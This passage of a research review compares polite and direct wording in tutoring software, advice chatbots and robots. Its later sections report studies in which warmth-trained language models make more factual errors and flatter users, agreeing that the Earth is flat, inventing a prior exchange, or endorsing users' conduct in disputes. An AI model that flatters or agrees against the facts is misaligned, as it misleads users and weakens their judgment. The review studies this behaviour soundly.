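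The contrast is clearer when students are grouped by engineering background. This makes sense because the software was built for engineers, who could manage with less help. But the analysis included only nine engineers, so one or two unusual students could have produced the difference.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Bruce McLaren and colleagues tried similar wording in ordinary chemistry courses. Their software taught stoichiometry, the arithmetic of how much of each substance takes part in a reaction, and gave hints and feedback without a hidden human. McLaren, Koedinger and Yaron's *Studying the Learning Effect of Personalization and Worked Examples* describes two studies from 2006, with 63 and 60 students, that compared a conversational style with an impersonal one. The style made no significant difference. Students improved in every version, so the hints may have mattered much more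 than their wording.

Richard Mayer, a psychologist who had worked on the factory experiments, suggested that the conversational style might not have been socially engaging enough, so the team switched to polite wording closer to the factory tutor's. Among 81 students, those with the polite version gained more, but the difference was marginally significant.

McLaren and Mayer then ran the chemistry tutor together in a laboratory and in schools in early 2009. The polite version used the wording "Let's convert the units of the first item", and the direct version used "Convert the units of the first item now". Students took one test immediately afterwards and another a week later.

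*A politeness effect in learning with web-based intelligent tutors* (McLaren, DeLeeuw and Mayer, 2011) reports the laboratory results, which come from college students. The table gives the polite tutor's advantage in standard deviations (*d*). Negative numbers mean students did better with the direct tutor.

| Prior knowledge of chemistry | Immediate test | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.78 | 0.51 |
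| High | −0.47 | −0.13 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.78 means that the average novice with the polite tutor outscored about 78% of novices with the direct one. Better-prepared students did worse with the polite tutor, though most of this disadvantage had disappeared a week later. Perhaps students who already know the chemistry want to be told the next step, and "let's" gets in the way or sounds patronising. The researchers did not test this explanation.

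In a classroom study of 132 high-school students, however, those who used the polite tutor did no better on either test than those who used the direct one (McLaren, DeLeeuw and Mayer, 2011, *Polite web-based intelligent tutors*). The same was true of students with low prior knowledge. Only the students who made the most errors while using the tutor seemed to benefit from politeness.

A laboratory study of language learning also found no overall gain. Wang and Johnson, in *The Politeness Effect in an Intelligent Foreign Language Tutoring System*, gave adults in Los Angeles two hours of lessons with Tactical Iraqi, software that teaches spoken Iraqi Arabic to military personnel. One direct correction was "No, that means 'This is a sergeant.' Try again." The polite version began with a remark that people usually find the question hard, gave the same translation, and ended with "How about we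 try it again?"

| Quiz questions | Polite feedback (25 people) | Direct feedback (25 people) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.08 | 6.56 | 0.63 |
| Spoken answers | 5.08 | 3.64 | 0.04 |
| Multiple choice | 1.92 | 2.68 | 0.18 |

Wang and Johnson emphasise the spoken answers, which were harder and closer to real conversation. In the pilot, the gain was also on the difficult questions. However, people took quizzes only on the lessons they had reached and earned a point for each right answer, so higher scores could partly reflect getting through more lessons. Confidence in learning Arabic rose more than twice as much with polite feedback as with direct, a larger difference than in the overall scores.

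### Why the results differ

McLaren and colleagues suggest that a subtle change in wording makes no difference in classrooms because students have other things to attend to and may get help from a teacher or a neighbour. The two 2009 studies fit this explanation, since they tested polite and direct versions of the same tutor. But the laboratory students were also older and at college, so age or education may explain the results instead. The Arabic study found no overall gain even in a laboratory.

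Alternatively, politeness may help novices but do nothing for advanced students, or even hold them back. McLaren and colleagues favour a version of this explanation based on social agency theory, which holds that social cues lead learners to treat the software as a partner and try harder to understand what it tells them. The laboratory scores and the factory results for non-engineers support the idea that novices gain more. The classroom results count against it, because students with low prior knowledge gained nothing from politeness. The Arabic study may also count against it, since most of the adults were presumably beginners.

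The benefit for students who made many errors is weaker evidence for politeness than it seems. The researchers counted errors while students were using the polite or direct tutor, so the tutor's wording could have affected which students were classed as making many errors. For example, if politeness prevented some weaker students from making errors, the students who made many errors with the polite tutor would not be comparable to those who did so with the direct tutor. Students who made many errors also saw more feedback than those who made few, so with the polite tutor they saw more politeness.

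Sample size explains some of the disagreement. As a rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

| True effect (d) | Students needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.78 (novices in the laboratory) | 26 |
| 0.70 (factory study) | 33 |
| 0.30 | 178 |
| 0.16 | 625 |

The last row is roughly the average effect for a class if half the students gained 0.78 and the other half lost 0.47. An experiment that ignored prior knowledge could easily miss an effect this small, even though the wording affected every student.

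Small samples cannot fully explain the classroom result, however. If half of the 132 students counted as novices, each version had about 33 of them, probably enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the laboratory. Together, these experiments suggest that polite wording has a small average effect on learning, or none. It may help struggling beginners more, but nobody has shown this reliably.

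### Politeness in real tutoring sessions

Studies of human tutoring have far larger samples, but lack random assignment. *On the role of politeness in online human–human tutoring* (Lin, Raković and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 14,000 dialogues between tutors and students. In sessions where the student solved the problem, tutors tended to be very polite at the start and more direct as the session went on. Successful students were also more polite than unsuccessful ones at the beginning and end of the session.

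These findings do not establish that tutors should begin politely and then become blunter. A tutor may become direct because the student is doing well and needs only a quick instruction, and a student who has just solved a problem has more reason to say thank you. Tutor and student also get to know each other during a session, which in Brown and Levinson's formula reduces the need for politeness whether or not the student is learning. Lin and colleagues found that politeness alone could not adequately predict which students would succeed.

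Politeness could also do harm if it makes tutors leave something out. *Managing Face Threats and Instructions in Online Tutoring* argues that human tutors often avoid direct negative feedback, possibly to protect the student's face. The Arabic software's polite correction similarly left out the word "No". A student could still work out that the answer was wrong, but the two versions differed in more than politeness.

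### Feedback from chatbots

Polite feedback may improve people's opinion of a chatbot even if it doesn't help them learn. In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, Brummernhenrich, Paulus and Jucks (2025) had 284 university students read a dialogue in which either a chatbot or a human teacher gave a student polite or direct feedback.

Readers rated the polite feedback giver higher on benevolence (meaning well) and communion (warmth and cooperation), and the direct one higher on agency (traits such as competence and assertiveness). They also considered the chatbot less benevolent than the teacher. The researchers measured perceived expertise and integrity too, but the only benefit of politeness they report for trustworthiness is in benevolence. A polite chatbot may therefore seem kinder but no more likely to be right.

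Because Brummernhenrich and colleagues assigned the versions at random, they can attribute these differences to the wording and the supposed author. But the participants read feedback on someone else's work, so they had no mistake of their own to feel bad about and nothing to learn from the correction.

Language-model tutors already tend to be polite. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) finds that all the models scored higher on politeness than expert human tutors. The models' replies were also longer and harder to read. It therefore matters whether the extra politeness helps students.

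No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied only the politeness of a language-model tutor and measured what students learned. Several come close:

- *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports that students whose tutor asked guiding questions after an error scored 9 percentage points higher than those who got explanations, on new questions about the skills they had practised. Guiding questions are among the factory tutor's polite tactics, but they also make students do more of the thinking.
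- *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026) compares feedback given all at once with feedback given in layers. Students learned more from the direct kind but had a better impression of the layered kind.
- Morris and Maes (2026), in *Human Feedback Attribution and Credibility Shape Learner Behavior in Computing Education*, used the same language model to write everyone's feedback, and varied whether learners believed it came from an AI or a human and how quickly it arrived.
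- *Mind the Style* (2026) compares a friendly chatbot with a direct one, but measures satisfaction and success at a task rather than learning.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run, since a language model can reword any correction and no hidden human tutor is needed. It would have to measure prior knowledge before the lesson, include several hundred novices, and test them again at least a week later. The polite and direct versions would need to give the same information. "No, antibiotics don't work on viruses" and "A lot of people think so, but antibiotics don't work on viruses" would be a reasonable pair. "Do you want to check whether antibiotics work on viruses?" is polite in the factory tutor's style, but it leaves out the answer.

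## Experiments with polite and direct advice

Polite wording seems to make little difference to how much the average student learns, but it may matter more when an assistant gives advice. Someone who mentions their dinner plans may hear "you shouldn't eat that" as interference in their own decision. Experiments on advice therefore measure whether people resent it and whether they intend to follow it.

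### Reactance and how researchers measure it

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966 to explain how people respond to threats to their freedom. According to *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019), the theory predicts that people react more strongly when the threatened freedom matters more to them. They then try to restore it. Some do what the message warned against, which researchers call a boomerang effect. Others come to like the forbidden option more, or think less of whoever sent the message. An assistant could therefore lose influence over a user's later decisions even if the user follows its advice this time.

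Brehm thought that nobody could measure reactance directly, so for decades researchers inferred it from behaviour, and could blame it almost whenever a message failed. In 2005 Dillard and Shen compared four ways of measuring it and found that a combination of anger and negative thoughts fitted their data best. Questionnaires now typically include statements like these, which come from *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*:

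| Measure | Typical statement |
|---|---|
| Perceived threat to freedom | "The message tried to make a decision for me." |
| Anger | "This message makes me feel irritated." |
| Negative thoughts | "The thoughts I had while watching this video were mostly unfavorable." |

Researchers ask about the threat separately because a message can annoy people for unrelated reasons, such as bad grammar. They also ask whether people intend to comply, since an irritated person may still take the advice.

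Wording that threatens freedom increases reactance on average. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pools 33 studies and reports a correlation of 0.20, equivalent to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. For anger alone the correlation is 0.21, and anger has a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion. If threatening wording affected persuasion only by making people angry, its effect would be about 0.21 × −0.23, or −0.05, which is very small. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found that results differed significantly between studies.

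### Three ways to advise against a pizza

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested three styles of advice from a chatbot on 158 people in the United States. Each participant imagined two situations. One mainly affected them personally (diet, sleep or spending), and the other affected society (travel, water use or voting in a referendum). In the diet scenario, for example, they had high blood pressure and had decided to eat better, but now wanted a large fast-food meal. They typed this intention into a chat, and GPT-4o replied in one of three styles:

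- **Direct:** "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese." The chatbot then told the user to follow the recommended diet.
- **Polite:** "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal", with a salad or veggie wrap as examples.
- **Verbal leakage**, a pretended slip of the tongue: "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle." A gentler suggestion followed.

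Each participant saw the same style in both situations and rated the messages on seven-point scales.

| Average rating | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

Polite advice scored 0.70 standard deviations lower than direct advice on anger, 0.77 lower on threat to freedom, and 0.81 higher on persuasiveness. These are large differences for a message of one or two sentences, but even the polite advice averaged below the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale.

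Participants also described in their own words how the reply had affected their plans. They said they would change their plans in 33% of the answers about polite advice, compared with 22% for verbal leakage and 11% for direct advice. The significance test treated all 316 answers as independent, although each person gave two. Even if the second answers added no information, the differences would still be significant (p would be about 0.035). A researcher classified the answers without knowing which style each person had seen, but any complaint about the chatbot's rudeness would have been a strong clue.

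Some participants described a boomerang effect. One said the direct chatbot "made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", even though they knew the advice was correct. Direct advice was less persuasive in the societal situations than in the personal ones (2.39 against 2.84), while polite advice was about equally persuasive in both. One participant objected that the chatbot "had no place in pushing me to vote or not".

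The verbal slips made participants about as angry as direct advice did and seemed about as threatening, but they were more persuasive. Reactance therefore can't fully explain what makes advice persuasive. Some participants enjoyed the slips and compared the chatbot to a sarcastic friend, while others found it rude or unreliable.

The evidence that politeness bored people is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Participants called the polite chatbot "bland", "generic" and "monotone" in their comments, and one expected to forget what it had said. But they did not rate boredom, and low surprise is not the same as boredom. The three styles also did not differ significantly in how much they caught people's attention or made them stop and think. Boredom could become a bigger problem after weeks of similar messages, but participants saw only two.

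The situations were also artificial. Participants had no pizza in front of them, and the researchers told them which intention to state. In the scenarios, they had already decided to follow the recommendation, so the chatbot was reminding them of their own goal. Advice that conflicts with what a user wants might provoke more reactance, however politely an assistant words it.

### Commands and missing reasons

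The direct chatbot gave orders rather than plainly worded advice, and its instructions did not require it to add reasons. The polite chatbot could mention benefits, such as a healthier meal or lower carbon emissions. Cox and colleagues deliberately chose a direct style that would threaten people's autonomy, as earlier researchers had done. Their experiment therefore compared bare commands with polite suggestions that often included a reason, so the results can't show which difference mattered.

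An earlier experiment varied the two separately. In *Don't touch that dial*, Heatherly, Baker and Canfield (2023) asked 500 people to imagine that a smart thermostat had notified them of a new temperature setting. The notifications used "might", "has", "will" or "must". Half the temperatures were within the range each person had said they preferred, and half were two degrees below it. Some notifications also gave the weather outside as a reason for the change.

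"Must" made people angrier than "might" (2.00 against 1.37 on a five-point scale) and seemed more threatening (3.03 against 2.21). These differences are about 0.75 and 0.97 standard deviations, at least as large as those between direct and polite advice in the pizza experiment, so forceful wording alone could account for much of the resentment in that experiment. The choice of word had no significant effect on how willing people were to accept the new temperature, though with about 125 people for each wording, this experiment could have missed a small effect.

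Giving a reason did seem to affect acceptance, mainly when people disliked the change. These are average ratings of how likely they were to accept it, out of five:

| New temperature | With weather report | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Within the preferred range | 3.68 | 3.65 |
| Two degrees too cold | 3.46 | 2.82 |

The weather report was a poor reason, since it did not explain why the house should be colder than its owner wanted. A real explanation might work better, or people might see its flaws and reject it. Heatherly and colleagues also call their evidence for this combined effect weak, because they had run many tests. Still, their results suggest that an assistant can reduce resentment by not giving orders, but may need to give reasons to get people to comply.

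### Caring or overly apologetic

Different kinds of politeness can have very different effects. In *Exploring How Politeness Impacts the User Experience of Chatbots*, Bowman, Cooney and colleagues (2024) asked 39 young adults to try three scripted chatbots for mood logging, in which people regularly record how they feel. Each participant used all three while pretending to be in a mildly pleasant situation, such as having had a relaxed day.

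The direct chatbot began, "Rate your mood on a scale of 1-5." A second chatbot used negative politeness and began, "Sorry to bother you, but would you mind logging your mood". A third used positive politeness and began, "Great to see you! Let's get logging."

| Average rating out of 7 | Direct | Apologetic | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 5.13 | 5.64 | 6.05 |
| Cares about me | 3.15 | 3.62 | 4.33 |
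| Trust | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.21 |
| Liking | 3.46 | 3.97 | 4.77 |
| Wish to continue | 3.79 | 3.97 | 4.56 |

Participants recognised the apologetic chatbot as more polite than the direct one, but its scores on the other measures were not significantly higher. In interviews, many called it condescending or too apologetic. They saw no reason for it to apologise when users would have chosen to install it. Its apology also implied that mood logging was a nuisance.

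Some of the condescension probably came from the apologetic chatbot's line after the last question, "That wasn't too hard was it." A participant pointed out that the user might have just described a terrible day. The line judges the user's experience, so it is a poor example of negative politeness, which is meant to reduce imposition. The experiment doesn't show that every apology or indirect request would have the same effect.

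Many participants found the friendly chatbot warm, and it made them more willing to talk about their feelings. A few found it pushy. When it said that some information would be "helpful for me to know", one participant wondered what it would do with the data. Participants trusted this chatbot more on average than the others, but its expression of interest made some people suspicious, though it reassured most. Others preferred the direct chatbot when they were in a hurry or had nothing to reflect on.

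### Insincere robots and firm refusals

In a study by Rea and colleagues, described by Cox and colleagues, a robot encouraged people to exercise. Participants found the polite version friendly but sometimes insincere, while the impolite version made them feel more competitive and exercise harder. People who want a coach may accept rudeness that they would resent from an assistant giving dietary advice. The situation can also change what people want. In a driving simulation by Lee and colleagues, which Bowman and colleagues review, a virtual assistant's politeness improved the experience when everything worked but made it worse when something failed.

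A robot may also have to tell someone that a request is wrong. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, had 31 people at a university play a worker who makes four improper requests while a teammate is out of the room. The robot answered each request in four ways:

- **Blunt:** "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable."
- **Friendly:** The robot called the worker "friend" and asked, "aren't you trying to get us written up today?"
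- **Formal:** The robot apologised and said it had a duty to remind the worker that "we don't ask such things".
- **Vague:** "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say."

Participants generally considered the blunt and formal replies more effective than the friendly and vague ones. How appropriate bluntness seemed depended on the request:

| Request | Blunt reply (out of 7) | Formal reply (out of 7) |
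|---|---|---|
| Reveal or tamper with the teammate's payment code | 5.77 | 5.87 |
| Cheat on the task | 5.48 | 6.07 |
| Agree that the teammate is incompetent | 4.45 | 5.68 |
| Help with a harmless prank | 4.74 | 5.77 |

Participants accepted a harsh refusal of the most serious request, but they thought a harsh refusal was much less suitable than a formal one when the worker insulted the teammate or proposed a prank.

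A larger study did not clearly reproduce this pattern. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues showed 200 people videos of the same exchanges online. Viewers again rated the blunt and formal replies the most effective, and the formal reply the most appropriate. But the request did not affect how the replies compared in effectiveness, and the evidence was inconclusive on whether it affected how they compared in appropriateness. Firmness therefore seems to suit a refusal, but it is less certain that it suits serious offences in particular.

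The friendly reply is a weak test of friendliness because it was sarcastic and didn't include a refusal. A robot that said "I like working with you both, but I won't give you Sam's code" would be friendly and clear. People also expect a refusal to set a limit, but when they ask for advice, they usually expect to make the decision themselves. The robot studies are therefore poor evidence for giving orders to people who ask for advice.

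### Four meanings of "blunt"

People may call advice blunt because it is short, because it gives an order, because it criticises them or because it lacks warmth. Suppose a user with a cold plans to take some leftover antibiotics. An assistant could reply:

"I'm sorry you have a cold. Antibiotics won't help, because they don't work on viruses. You could leave the tablets in the box."

Each version below changes one feature and keeps the others as constant as possible.

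| Change | Reply |
|---|---|
| Shorter | "Sorry about your cold. Antibiotics don't work on viruses, so you could skip them." |
| Command | "I'm sorry you have a cold. Antibiotics won't help, because they don't work on viruses. You must leave the tablets in the box." |
| Criticism | "I'm sorry you have a cold. That's a careless plan, because antibiotics don't work on viruses. You could leave the tablets in the box." |
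| No warmth | "You mentioned that you have a cold. Antibiotics won't help, because they don't work on viruses. You could leave the tablets in the box." |

All five replies contradict the user, because any accurate answer must. The critical reply also judges the user's plan. All five give the same reason, because the thermostat experiment suggests that omitting a reason has separate effects.

Of these four contrasts, only the command has had a fairly clean test, when the thermostat's "might" became "must". The other experiments combined several changes:

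- **Brevity:** The direct chatbot's advice about food was usually short, and one participant wanted "more fluff or flair", but it was also commanding and gave no reasons.
- **Criticism:** The pretended slips criticised the user's choice, but they also added hesitation and humour. The robot's blunt reply combined criticism with a flat refusal.
- **Warmth:** The friendly mood-logging chatbot was warmer than the direct one, but it also wrote more, thanked the user and referred to itself as "I".

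Users who ask for a blunt assistant may want short answers without sympathy, like the mood-logging participants in a hurry, but still resent orders. A developer who made the assistant bossy or critical would be giving them something they hadn't asked for.

### Manipulation and real choice

A critic could call polite wording manipulative if it makes people more willing to follow advice without giving them any better reason to. The polite chatbot's instructions provide some support for this criticism. GPT-4o was to respect the user's freedom to choose, but to "ultimately tell the user not to follow their intended behavior". The chatbot had the same goal whichever style it used, and "I respect your choice" may have served mainly to make people less resistant.

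A defender of polite wording could reply that people do have a choice. An assistant can't stop anyone from eating a pizza, so "you could" describes the situation more accurately than "you must". Commands can also distort people's judgment, as they did for the participant who wanted to watch television out of spite. On this view, polite wording lets people consider the advice on its merits.

Research on reminding people that they can refuse is compatible with both views, since the reminder is true but could work as well for a salesperson as for a doctor. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Carpenter and Pascual in which a direct request followed by a "but you are free" statement seemed less threatening than a direct or a polite request, and more people complied.

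Offering people an actual choice may also have a different effect from respectful wording. *Identifying the Most Autonomy-Supportive Message Frame in Digital Health Communication* describes an experiment that varied the two separately in an online programme to help Dutch adults eat more vegetables. People given a choice rated the programme higher overall. They also tended to feel that it supported their autonomy more, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

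The defence is convincing for replacing "you must" with "you could" when the decision is the user's. It does not cover the pretended slips, because the chatbot was faking an accident to convey criticism. It also does not show that politeness improves people's decisions, since all the advice in the pizza experiment was sensible. Suppose that polite wording persuades an extra 22% of people, as it did there, and works equally well for bad advice. If 100 people each receive one piece of advice and 90 of them receive good advice, about 20 more people will follow good advice and two more will follow bad advice. That is a net benefit if the mistakes are minor, but it might not be if the two people take a dangerous dose of a drug.

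Whether the user has a real choice also depends on how the assistant responds to a refusal. The pizza experiment could not test this because each conversation ended with the chatbot's advice. An assistant leaves the decision with the user if it accepts the refusal or explains its reasons when asked, but not if it says "it's up to you" and then repeats the advice in every later reply.

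## What happens to accuracy when models are trained to be warm

In the experiments on tutoring and advice, researchers controlled each message, so they could change its tone while keeping its content roughly the same. A company that trains or instructs a model to be warm has less control, because the model then writes millions of answers that nobody checks. The training could change what those answers claim as well as how they sound.

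In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models from 2024 to be warmer: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. All five made more mistakes afterwards. Another team has since disputed that warmth was the cause.

### Training models to sound like a close friend

In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers, and had GPT-4o rewrite every answer to sound warmer. They instructed it, in a prompt the preprint gives in full, to write "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend", with reassurance, validation of the user's feelings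 and the word "we". GPT-4o also had to preserve every fact and add little length, and the researchers compared 50 rewritten answers with the originals to check that it had done so.

A program measured warmth by calculating whether a model's answers were more typical of text that follows "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models' answers warmer. Each original model and its warm version then answered open-ended questions from four tests, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

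| Test | Content | Rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as if about the user's relative | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other false claims | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. After adjusting for differences between tests and models, Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Their abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but none of the averages above reaches 10, so that range presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions.

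In one of the preprint's sample exchanges, a user asked the warm version of Mistral Small who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The model apologised for "the mix-up earlier", told the user "You're absolutely right" and named John Swinney. There had been no earlier exchange, and the correct answer was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

### Sadness and false beliefs

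The researchers also added sentences about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or the stakes. Sometimes they included a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. In one example, the user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
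|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Most of the effect of emotion came from sadness, since the results for anger and happiness did not differ significantly from those for the question alone. The researchers used a small set of hand-written sentences, so other expressions of sadness might have a different effect.

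The warm models' error rate was about 7 points higher even when the user expressed no belief, so false beliefs account for only about 4 points of the 11-point gap. Warmth training did make models more sycophantic, but most of the extra errors came from something else.

### What the controls rule out

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the errors:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
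|---|---|---|
| The models lost general ability | Multiple-choice knowledge questions and mathematics | Scores held up, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on knowledge |
| Training weakened their safeguards | Harmful requests | Warm and original models refused at similar rates |
| Warm answers were shorter | Statistical adjustment for length | The average rise fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 points |
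| Any retraining on these conversations does damage | Training on cold rewrites of the answers | Results ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer |

The last control is the most informative, because the cold models learned from the same conversations. But GPT-4o had made the cold answers concise and direct as well as unemotional. If directness improves accuracy, it could have hidden some damage from the retraining. A model trained on the original answers would have been a more neutral comparison, but the study didn't include one.

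The researchers also used a system prompt to instruct three of the original models to be warm, without retraining them. Accuracy again tended to fall, but by less and not consistently across models and tests. The largest drops occurred when users stated false beliefs, reaching 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B.

### A neutral comparison

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing control. They rebuilt a larger set of 15,870 ChatGPT conversations and trained three small models on either the original answers or warm rewrites. They also made 4,803 separate examples resembling the test questions and trained the models on warm answers to them.

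Averaging their scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Conversations, original answers | Conversations, warm answers | Test-like questions, warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −9.0 | −5.3 | −0.7 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 | −0.6 |

Training on the unaltered answers lowered accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was distribution shift, a mismatch between the training material and the tests. The models were trained on long, casual conversations but tested on single factual questions.

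This is a serious objection to the original finding, but it may apply only to small models. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, and found little sign that retraining itself did damage. Shi and colleagues trained only models with about 8 billion parameters, and Llama 8B was the only model in the earlier study that lost general knowledge. Retraining could therefore explain the errors of small models, while warmth explains those of larger ones. Training a large model on the unaltered answers would test this.

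Distribution shift also can't explain drops that occur without any training. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a warm system prompt, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. Some of that drop may be due to the scoring, which was based on matching the expected answer and could have penalised chatty replies. The same prompt halved Llama 8B's score for medical reasoning but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a detailed prompt led it to work through the problems.

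Shi and colleagues also did not clearly replicate the finding that emotional messages are especially risky for warm models. When they embedded test questions in sad, angry, happy or desperate messages, accuracy on medical reasoning fell by 14 points for the Llama model without warmth training and by only 4 for the warm version. The model without warmth training sometimes referred the user to crisis support and left the medical question unanswered.

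Evidence from other recent models is mixed. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that more sycophantic personas were less accurate under conversational pressure but had similar general knowledge, much like the warm models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested agreeable personas in 13 open models with up to 20 billion parameters. Agreeableness made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B notably more sycophantic, but in some of the others, more agreeable personas were no more sycophantic or were less so.

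### Why warmth training might cause errors

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to associate warm wording with agreement from human conversation, which contains many white lies and softened truths. Raters may also have rewarded pleasant answers over correct ones during earlier training. Fine-tuning for warmth could then strengthen both habits. This explanation fits the extra errors on false beliefs, and the system-prompt results suggest that the association exists before any warmth training, but no control tested the explanation directly.

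The models may have learned a character as well as a tone. The rewritten answers validated feelings even when users had asked about code or history. A model trained on them might start to behave like a supportive friend in other ways, including being less strict about accuracy. The cold control is compatible with this, since a model that imitates a terse expert might become more careful.

Warmth could also make a model reluctant to correct people. That can't be the whole explanation, because errors on TriviaQA rose by 4.9 points even when the user had said nothing that needed correcting.

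Rewriting the training answers may have introduced mistakes. Even if all 50 answers the researchers checked were accurate, up to about 6% of the full set could have contained altered facts. Training on a few wrong answers seems unlikely to cause all the models' errors, but the controls do not rule it out as a contributor. Given those controls, short answers and weaker safeguards are poor explanations for the errors, and so is a general loss of ability in the case of the larger models.

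### Sycophancy as excessive protection of face

Most tests of sycophancy check whether a model accepts a false statement. They miss questions such as "Was I wrong to ignore my sister's calls?", where the user may want approval but has made no claim to verify. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses Goffman's concept of face to define social sycophancy as excessively preserving the user's desired self-image. This definition covers flattery, agreement and failing to challenge the user. The paper classes avoiding correction as protecting negative face, although in Brown and Levinson's theory a correction mainly threatens positive face.

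They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed certain behaviours, and its labels agreed with human ones at least 83% of the time. On 3,027 requests for advice, the averages were:

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's emotions or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
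| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

The human answers came from online advice, which can be blunt, so the gap does not show that every additional validating answer was excessive. The researchers avoided this problem by testing consistency. They took 1,591 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's side. On average, in 48% of the disputes, models told both parties they were not in the wrong. The rate was 15% for Claude and Gemini, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

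The two verdicts can't both be right if one person was clearly at fault. But each version gives only one side, and GPT-4o may have made the wrongdoer's account more sympathetic than the facts justified. A person who read only that version might also have been misled.

Training models on human preference data may encourage this behaviour. In three collections of advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% of the preferred answers avoided clear guidance, compared with 54% of the rejected ones. These differences are small, and the preferred answers may have been better in other ways, but training can amplify a slight bias.

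### What validating answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied the effects on users. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They write in their summary that models did so "49% more often than humans", but the figure is in percentage points, so this wording understates the gap. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of the ordinary requests for advice, and The Decoder reports that even the least sycophantic model's rate was 38 points higher.

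In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, participants then received AI replies that either endorsed their behaviour in a dispute or disapproved of it. Some imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit story. Others discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat. These are the estimated effects of endorsement, on seven-point scales:

| Participant's rating | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Real dispute (800 people) |
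|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Participants also had more trust in the endorsing AI's capability and integrity. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had seen disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had seen endorsing ones. The endorsing replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may partly explain the difference.

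The experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to interpret neutral replies as approval. The results therefore compare approval with disapproval, and some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Some participants may also have been right in their real disputes, in which case their greater confidence was not a mistake.

The experiment on imagined disputes also separated warmth from approval. Half of the endorsing replies and half of the disapproving ones were warm and human-like, and the rest were neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were right or wanted to make amends. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but one as large as that of endorsement would have been obvious. Approval misled people whether it was warm or neutral, and warm disapproval did not leave them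 noticeably more convinced that they were right than neutral disapproval did.

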